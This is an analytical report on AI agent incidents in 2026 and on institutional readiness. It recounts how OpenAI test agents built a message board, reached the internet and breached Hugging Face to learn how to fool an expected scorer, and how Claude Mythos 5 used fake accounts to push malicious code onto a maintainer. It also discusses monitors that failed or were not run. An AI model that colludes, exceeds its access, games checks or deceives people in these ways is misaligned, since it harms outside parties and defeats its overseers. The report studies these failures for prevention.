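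An editor's interests can also change the proportions. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to search earlier local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, and all 15 involve AI-generated or manipulated media. His research into a country of fewer than two million people therefore probably raised the recorded share of deliberate harm. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency.

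The rules for what counts as an incident have a similar effect. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 487 records involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The agent itself acted in 78 percent of the records. But 285 of them are research demonstrations or responsibly reported security flaws, and only five of those led to actual consequences. Across the whole registry, 184 records led to actual consequences. The agent itself acted in 67 percent of these, and a person acted on the AI's output in another 17 percent.

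Finally, counting incidents gives each the same weight. In Atherton's list, a US strike on an Iranian primary school that reportedly involved an AI targeting system is one incident. So is an Arizona graduation ceremony at which an AI name-reading system reportedly skipped some graduates and announced others wrongly. Weighting incidents by severity would be better in principle, since rare failures may do more harm than hundreds of small frauds. However, the two experts' severity ratings in MIT's test had a kappa of only 0.31, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

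## Were people or models at fault in the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. The agents left tens of thousands of messages and a written record of their reasoning, so investigators had far more to work with than news reports.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. However, the agents could install software from a shared internal server, and that server could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI released with it describe what happened:

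- 12 May: During a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board.
- Late May: Agents reached the internet through the server. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw agents going online without permission.
- 27 June: A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.
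- 4–7 July: The agents' heavy use of the server made it crash. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and then resumed testing.
- 8 July: Agents created a new message board and got back onto the internet.
- 11–13 July: They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the breach. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe.
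- 19–21 July: A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It told Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st.

The agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and about 700 joined the attack.

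### Did the agents do what OpenAI asked?

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, and Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, said that the model had done what it was told. This view places the fault in the instructions. It is somewhat plausible because OpenAI had told the agents to break into software and had switched off the filters that normally block such work.

Critics replied that the agents had broken their instructions to score higher. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published its exact prompt. But METR found that each agent was clearly instructed to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope", and METR found that agents generally recognised this and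 joined in anyway.

The agents' motive also counts against Stamos and Woodward. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions online. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours of finding each other, but they believed a scoring program would also read the record of their actions to check that they had used the permitted flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked and how to fool it. If METR is right, the agents knew the rule and were trying to look as if they had followed it.

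OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents expected, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. The argument about instructions therefore still holds in part, because OpenAI's scoring did not enforce what its prompt required. With this information, an agent optimizing only for its score would have had no reason to follow the prompt.

The critics blamed both the models and OpenAI, which they thought had failed to contain and monitor them. They added that the breach was weak evidence about how well OpenAI's alignment methods work, because the company had not disclosed which ones it had used on these models. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. METR's understanding is that this was not a "helpful-only" model (one trained to go along with any request), but OpenAI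 redacted some details of its training. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test.

### What the models learned in training

OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a task and training strengthens those that earn a reward. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

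In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools had no way to set one. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. Unauthorised messages between agents remained about as common, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to each other, rose sharply.

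This is good evidence that the behaviour began before the July test, but weaker evidence that the rewards caused the breach. OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed. Researchers would have to train a similar model without rewarding such workarounds and give it the same test to find out whether they did.

Impossible tasks also seem to have mattered. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into using the specified flaw. The agents rarely gave up, and those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board.

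Still, an impossible task did not force an agent to attack anyone. A few agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Another first wrote that it should not harm real systems, then continued when a second agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks they carried the habit into a setting where nobody had authorised it. In METR's sample of 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack, over 90 percent joined in.

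### What OpenAI's staff left off and overlooked

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking. It wanted to know what the models could do, and it would have learned little about their skill if they had refused every task. But it had also left off other protections that it uses elsewhere. One was the standard instructions and software around its products, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. Another was a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI also did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. The monitors need not have affected the results, because they only had to read what the agents wrote.

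OpenAI later tested how much two of these protections, the standard instructions and software, would have helped. It found that they can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and "can" suggests that the reduction was not always so large. When many agents are running, a hundredfold drop for each one also reduces the chance of a breach by less than that. If 10,000 agents each had a 1 percent chance of attacking an outside system, about 100 of them would do so. If the chance fell to 0.01 percent, there would be one attack on average, and a 63 percent chance of at least one. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and any of them could tell the others what it had found.

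OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had studied the incident by then, so the July version might have done worse. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff who received one on 27 June let the run continue.

The team that saw the message board in late May did not convey its significance to the people who later handled the server crash. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in its shorter account that they "should have". Such signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, but that does not fully excuse the June decision, because the responders already knew that the agents had turned the server into a message board and were using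 it to move through the network.

OpenAI has not explained why staff thought the run could continue. It says that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may be why staff repaired the server without asking what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

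### Which change would have prevented the breach?

The table lists several factors instead of one cause, following *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. The last column is a judgement based on the published evidence, because neither OpenAI nor METR estimated the effect of each change separately.

| Contributing factor | What could have changed | Would that alone have prevented the breach? |
|---|---|---|
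| Training rewarded workarounds | Reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping | Possibly, if the lesson held for nearly every agent |
| Many tasks were probably impossible | Remove tasks that no model had solved | Possibly, since most of the agents' discussion concerned these tasks |
| Agents could leave each other messages | Give each agent a separate server | Possibly, since they relied heavily on shared discoveries |
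| OpenAI left off its standard instructions and software | Use them in the test | Uncertain with so many agents |
| Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning | Run the monitors and stop the test after an alert | Probably, but only if staff acted quickly |
| Staff did not follow up the warnings in May and June | Halt such tests until the cause was clear | Probably, if they had found and closed the route to the internet |
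| The shared server could reach the internet | Cut the connection and supply software in advance | Very probably |
| Hugging Face had unknown flaws, and its users had exposed credentials | Fix the flaws and cancel the credentials | Perhaps, but agents might have found another way in or another target |

Cutting the server's connection to the internet is the best single answer. The agents would have been just as ready to cheat, but they would have had no obvious way to reach Hugging Face. After the incident, OpenAI blocked outside connections from these test environments and then removed the server from them. Cutting the connection might still not have been enough, because the agents later took over part of OpenAI's cloud systems and might have found another way out from there.

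This remedy is an engineered safeguard, but someone had to decide that the test needed it. It also works only for agents that can do their jobs offline. Many agents need the internet for ordinary work, and for them it matters much more whether the model keeps to its task.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

OpenAI trained the agents and ran the test, so it was responsible whether the main failure was in the models or in its staff's decisions. Responsibility is more divided in a second case from the same month, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. As in OpenAI's test, the model had to retrieve a flag, this time from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with some safety filters off and open access to the internet, so Mythos 5 did not have to break out of anything.

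In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. A maintainer noticed and refused. According to a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI said it knew of no real-world harm but had never before seen a model deceive a real person so severely without prompting.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. If those 43 were all of its runs, other models did so in only one of the remaining 79. That difference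 is too large to be due to chance. If AISI tested every model under similar conditions, the open internet connection cannot explain the difference either, and something about Mythos 5 must have made such actions more likely.

One excuse for the model is that it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the scenario in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

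So a false belief does not seem to be the whole explanation. But the targets in the replays really were simulated, and a model that detected this might have behaved differently with a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were more prominent in Mythos 5.

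Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and some of the company's earlier ones to weak operational security and to two alignment problems in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests. It holds that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

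Newer models behaved better in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being in a test. The answer matters because models that behave well only when they suspect a test could still attack people in ordinary use.

### When people gave Claude the wrong information

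Anthropic's incidents are a clearer case of human error. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online. An agent that attacks a real company under those conditions has much more excuse than one that goes ahead after noting that its target is outside the task.

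Anthropic still saw motivated reasoning in these cases. A correct configuration would not have fixed that, but it would probably have prevented all four incidents. The company also had trouble finding the incidents. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some from runs with internet access, including one from January 2026 that contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

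### What outside investigators could examine

Researchers from METR and Redwood had unusually good access to evidence about the agents' part in the Hugging Face breach. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and obtained the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

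They saw much less of the human side. Their agreement with OpenAI covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. They could not run the main model, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. In effect, the agreement fixed in advance where the search for causes would stop. Most of what is publicly known about missed warnings and missing monitors therefore comes from OpenAI, whereas the evidence that the agents knowingly broke their instructions has independent support.

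Even the evidence about the agents is limited by the researchers' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. These were far too long for three people to read in six days. The researchers caught the model making mistakes and judging the agents too charitably. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

In the British case, AISI investigated an incident in its own test, and Anthropic separately assessed its own model. Each had some reason to emphasise the other's part, so their agreement that both security and alignment failed is more convincing. Anthropic has said it plans to have METR independently review this incident and Anthropic's own earlier ones. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. A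 state attorney general can ask why the June run continued without OpenAI's consent, which METR would need.

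## What is institutional readiness, and how far does it lag behind AI?

California's law on reporting dangerous AI incidents had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August 2026 a state official told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law was passed in time but didn't cover this event. Institutions can lag behind technology because their rules cover the wrong things or go unenforced, as well as because the rules come late, which is what people usually mean. Each problem needs a different remedy.

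### Where the idea of lag comes from

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in his book *Social Change* (1922). He thought that the parts of a society depend on each other, so a change in one part requires changes in others, which may take decades. In his time, technology usually changed first, and laws and customs followed. His main example was compensation for injured workers. American factories installed many dangerous machines in the late nineteenth century, but courts kept applying older rules that made it hard for injured workers to win any compensation. Most states replaced those rules with compensation laws only after 1910.

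Ogburn could estimate that lag because he knew how the law had eventually adjusted. Nobody knows yet what well-adjusted law for AI would look like, so it is hard to estimate how far today's institutions lag behind.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't tell which of its effects will matter. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, when governments accepted that exhaust from leaded petrol was harming children, car makers had been designing engines around the fuel for decades. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could reverse and to look for early signs of error.

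*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Governments that act too soon may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's law is partly meant to escape this dilemma by making companies produce evidence about risks, which legislators can use to write better rules. This works only if companies report the events legislators most need to know about.

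Legal scholars call the lag of law behind technology the "pacing problem". In a 2011 book, Gary Marchant and colleagues used the term for the growing gap between accelerating technologies and legislatures, agencies and courts that work at much the same speed as before. A rule that takes two years to write will still be current if the technology changes substantially every ten years, but four generations out of date when it takes effect if the technology changes every six months. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, accepts that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow and concludes that governments should start by requiring transparency.

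### Does the technology always move first?

Companies decide what to build and when to release it, and investors and governments decide what to fund. Different decisions could narrow the gap even if regulators worked no faster. These accounts can obscure those choices by making it sound as if technology moves by itself and institutions can only try to keep up. Ogburn accepted part of this objection, writing in a 1957 essay that the part of society that changes first could be political or ideological as well as technological.

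Governments have sometimes set rules before the technology needed to meet them was proven. In 1970 the US Congress required car makers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 percent within a few years, although the companies had no proven way to do it. The government postponed some deadlines, but catalytic converters became common on American cars from the 1975 models.

California nearly acted early on AI too. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required leading developers to have an outside safety audit every year and to keep a way to shut down their models. Eight of the state's members of Congress objected that the dangers were "hypothetical", Mission Local reported, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, according to KQED's *How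 OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law in 2025.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He was running for Congress when he said so, and nobody can know what the auditors would have found. Still, the bill was ready almost two years before the breach, so slow drafting can't explain why California had no audits.

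Legislators also weakened SB 53 before it passed. To meet opponents' concerns, they dropped independent audits due to start in 2030 and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. An analysis from the California Legislature shows that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed the duty to report hacking so that it covers only cases of physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

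Collingridge's dilemma fits these changes better than the pacing problem does, because opponents in 2024 and 2025 could truthfully reply that nobody had publicly documented an incident of this kind. The pacing problem explains none of the changes, since the legislators started with stricter rules and gave them up.

### Readiness to adopt a technology

Research on "institutional readiness" has often started from a different worry, that useful inventions go unused. In *Aligning technology and institutional readiness*, the sociologists Webster and Gardner (2019) studied the adoption of regenerative medicine, in which doctors treat patients with living cells. Engineers often rate an invention by its technology readiness level, a nine-step scale from first idea to actual use that grew out of work at NASA in the 1970s. Webster and Gardner argued that a treatment can score highly on this scale and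 still be unworkable in a hospital that lacks, for instance, staff with the right skills or a system for recording how patients do afterwards.

Webster and Gardner proposed eight categories of institutional readiness, including the capacity to adopt an innovation, strategic focus and formal evaluation. Unlike technology readiness levels, the categories have no fixed order, so a hospital could be good at adopting new treatments but poor at evaluating them. They chose "institutional" over "organisational" because a hospital also depends on regulators, suppliers and others outside it.

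When a hospital isn't ready for a cell therapy, its patients usually don't get it, so they miss the benefits but also avoid the risks. But many people adopt AI without waiting for any institution to be ready. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that an agent system Meta released in September quickly reached more than four million users. A country can therefore be very ready to adopt AI and, partly for that reason, less able to handle the harm when something goes wrong.

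### What the readiness indices measure

Policymakers and journalists often rely on two international indices of AI readiness. The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* combined official data with surveys, including some of perceptions, from eight institutions, according to a note on the index. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the other index. For 2025, the consultancy changed the index's central question from how prepared a government is to use AI in public services to how far it can harness AI to benefit the public, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*.

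The IMF scores below come from NDTV's *International Monetary Fund maps 174 countries' artificial intelligence readiness*. The Oxford results come from Cruz's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025) and Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*.

| Index | Coverage | Areas it covers | Some results |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | 174 economies, as of 2023 | Digital infrastructure; skills and labour market policies; innovation and economic integration; regulation and ethics | Singapore 0.80, Denmark 0.78, United States 0.77, China 0.63 (31st), India 0.49 (72nd) |
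| Oxford Insights | 195 countries, 2025 edition | Policy capacity; governance; AI infrastructure; public sector adoption; development and diffusion; resilience | China 75.55 out of 100 (6th), Singapore 7th, South Korea 8th, Philippines 57.76 (49th), Egypt 57.5 (51st) |

China ranks 31st in one index and 6th in the other. The indexes describe different years, but China is unlikely to have overtaken 25 countries in two years, so most of the difference probably comes from what each compiler chose to count.

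The World Bank describes the IMF index as a measure of readiness to adopt and integrate AI. Advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32 (Vota, 2026, *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence*). Better digital infrastructure raises a country's score, but it also lets a faulty or malicious AI system reach more people there. The United States has one of the highest scores, yet in September 2026 no general American law required developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters).

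Oxford's index comes closer to measuring how a country would handle harm, because it covers governance and resilience, but its overall ranking can still mislead. Egypt, like Britain, Serbia and Australia, has a perfect score for policy capacity, but it scores only 62.81 for resilience. Four such different countries all get full marks, so the policy capacity category may measure whether a government has the right policies on paper more than whether it could carry them out.

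CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* concludes from the index that the main challenges ahead are more institutional than technological. The index can't support that comparison because it rates countries, not AI models, so a government's score would be the same even if models became much less reliable.

### Four abilities

A more direct way to assess readiness is to look at what institutions must do when an AI system causes harm or nearly does:

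- Notice: find out in time that something has gone wrong.
- Decide: have someone with the authority to choose a response, and some rule for choosing it.
- Act: carry out the response before the harm spreads.
- Learn: find out why it happened and change practices or rules.

The response to any one incident depends on the first three in sequence. Suppose the authorities notice 30 percent of serious incidents, make a sound decision in 90 percent of those cases, and carry out 90 percent of those decisions in time. They would then deal properly with about 24 percent of all serious incidents. Perfect decisions and execution would raise this only to 30 percent, while noticing twice as many incidents would raise it to 49 percent.

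Nobody has real figures for these rates. The evidence about 2026 consists of dates from particular incidents, the wording of laws and expert judgement.

### Noticing

The nearest thing to a measurement of the lag is the time between an AI incident and its disclosure. In the three cases below, the public found out months after the model first acted. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Another model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website in May and August, and Anthropic disclosed them in October. Mission Local reported that in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May.

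These are only the incidents that somebody eventually found. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, pointed out that no reporting law had revealed the recent incidents. The public had heard of them from outside researchers, government testers, companies that agents had broken into, and the developers themselves. Matias and Zhang note that similar incidents at other developers came to light only after OpenAI's announcement.

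Reporting laws could shorten the delays, but the current ones leave large gaps:

| Jurisdiction | Deadline | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | 15 days | Mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury |
| European Union | Depends on the type of incident | No duty to hold an independent investigation |
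| United States, federal law | No general deadline for AI incidents | Public companies have four business days to disclose cybersecurity incidents, if these matter to investors |

According to Mission Local, California's law also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but only outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents injured nobody and were taking part in an evaluation. New York's law may have the same gap. San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that New York's bill would require reports even when an incident had only the potential for serious harm, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a post on an AI incident blog, describes the final law as covering loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.

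A regulator who hears only about injuries will learn little about how control fails. If one failure in 50 injures someone, the regulator will miss the other 49. GovAI therefore recommends that companies also report near misses, and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities of the breach, but companies there may still be unsure what they have to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that a literal reading of the Act's definition of a serious incident could defeat the purpose of reporting.

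Even a well-written duty works only if companies obey it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date" whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Employees could help reveal violations, but New York's law, unusually, does not protect whistleblowers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Smaller developers and individual users present another difficulty. New York's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Matias and Zhang describe a University of Toronto demonstration of a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. The worm was powered by AI models that anyone can download, and it changed its strategy as it spread. When someone runs such a model on their own machine, its developer can't see what it does and would have nothing to report.

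### Deciding

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble weeks before the breach but let the test continue. The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats such decisions as part of safety. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that the risk from a worrying discovery depends largely on whether a company escalates it or plays it down. They recommend assessing organisations as well as AI systems, but note that audits of organisational safety are "not common".

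They don't say how uncommon, so this is an expert impression rather than a measurement. It is still fairly strong, because the contributors include people who work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The same report is inconsistent about how many recent incidents companies could have prevented with existing methods. Its executive summary says "many", while the main text says "some" were "likely" preventable through measures such as monitoring and adversarial testing. Neither gives a count. Bengio and colleagues recommend research into why companies fail to apply safeguards that are already available.

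AI companies can improve their decisions under pressure by making them in advance, for example by promising to pause development if they approach certain dangers. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises.

Utah offers a more encouraging example. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a state-approved pilot began there in October 2026, with an AI system from Nolla Health issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the system's decisions after the prescriptions are issued, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

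This is close to what Collingridge recommended, because the state can change its mind while few patients depend on the service. But the first stages will mainly catch common errors. If one patient in 200 received a harmful prescription, and physicians recognised every such case, they would still have a 61 percent chance of finding none among the first 100 patients, and about an 8 percent chance of finding none among 500. The pilot is also too new to show whether the plan works, but it is evidence that a state can design a cautious approval process for a narrow, fairly low-risk use of AI.

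### Acting

Regulators can sometimes use existing laws to investigate AI companies. Since 1938 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has had the power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News. Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

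This is good evidence against the strongest version of the pacing problem, but an inquiry alone does not provide a remedy. Merken and Scarcella explain that the FTC could act if a company misrepresented the safety of its systems, for example by hiding known weaknesses. A company that found alarming behaviour in a test might still have no clear duty to disclose it if nobody had lost money or data.

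New powers are of limited use to an agency without enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed framework that would require a federal centre to test new models before release. The centre couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the tests ran past a deadline. If the centre had too few testers to keep pace with new models, the requirement would have little force.

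Regulators are also too slow to stop an attack in progress. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours, according to KQED, so neither a 72-hour nor a 15-day deadline would have helped. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself. In an attack like that, the readiness of the engineers who run the systems matters most.

Computer security specialists have had decades of practice responding to newly discovered flaws, and it helped them in October 2026. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, found and reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported. News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget.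 Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no mass exploitation.

People noticed, decided and acted within days, without a new law. The outcome doesn't prove the fixes prevented a disaster, because attackers might have been slow anyway and some attacks may have gone undetected. PHP's developers also had a well-defined fault to repair and an established way to distribute the fix. If a model tends to ignore the limits of its task, its developer may have to retrain it and then find out whether the training worked.

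### Learning

People can learn more from incidents if they agree on what to record. As of July 2025, there was no consensus definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face breach, the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA proposed definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI.) In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. The definition covers incidents in training, testing and ordinary use, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a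 control incident.

The Hugging Face breach fits this definition, although it fell outside California's. The agencies also advise developers to restrict agents' network access and to limit messages between agents to intended channels. Both measures would have obstructed OpenAI's agents. However, all ten practices are voluntary, and the agencies left a common severity scale for future work.

Parts of the government had been working on the subject before the breach. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop with more than 400 people, partly on gaps in preparedness for AI incidents. NIST announced the resulting report in November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). By then, several of the incidents that such preparation might have helped with had already happened.

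Learning also requires someone to find out what went wrong. GovAI notes that the European rules require neither independent investigations nor regular sharing of lessons between developers. It recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data companies must keep, and follow-up checks that companies have fixed the problems.

Hoefer points out that a frank report on what engineers knew, and when, helps other developers prevent the next incident, but also helps anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. An active FTC may therefore make companies less candid. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. New York instead exempts companies' reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny. That may make companies franker with the state, but outside researchers will learn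 less.

The events of 2026 have changed some minds. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for a stronger SB 53, Mission Local reported. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises the act's sponsors for substantially revising an earlier bill in seven weeks.

Even a quickly drafted bill can take years to take effect. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to report serious cyber incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents operators had to report.

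## Does the claim weaken the case for technical safety work on AI?

The claim that people cause most harm weakens the case for technical safety only as part of a longer argument. That argument has four premises:

1. People caused most of the harm from past technologies.
2. Harm from AI will be of the same kind.
3. Effort should follow the share of harm, so a cause of 80 percent of the harm should get about 80 percent of the effort.
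4. Technical work does little about harm that people cause.

If all four premises are true, most of the effort should go to something other than technical safety. Whether that means less technical work than today depends on its current share. If models caused 20 percent of the harm and technical safety received 5 percent of the money, the same premises would justify quadrupling its share.

### Did people cause most past harm?

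The claim is true if "caused" covers the decisions of designers, managers and regulators as well as operators' mistakes. But in that sense, people also cause most of the harm that technical work is meant to prevent, such as harm from training that rewards a model for cheating.

More narrowly, "caused" could mean that the person using the technology made the last mistake or meant to do harm. Technical work may seem less relevant to such harm, but there is weaker evidence that most harm is of this kind. For example, American transport investigators cited organisations more often than individuals. The argument therefore relies on the wide meaning to count past harm and on the narrow one to dismiss technical work.

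Someone could avoid this problem by talking only about deliberate misuse. Allmendinger and colleagues classified 43 percent of 9,001 recorded AI incidents as deliberate misuse, a large share but not a majority.

### Will harm from AI be of the same kind?

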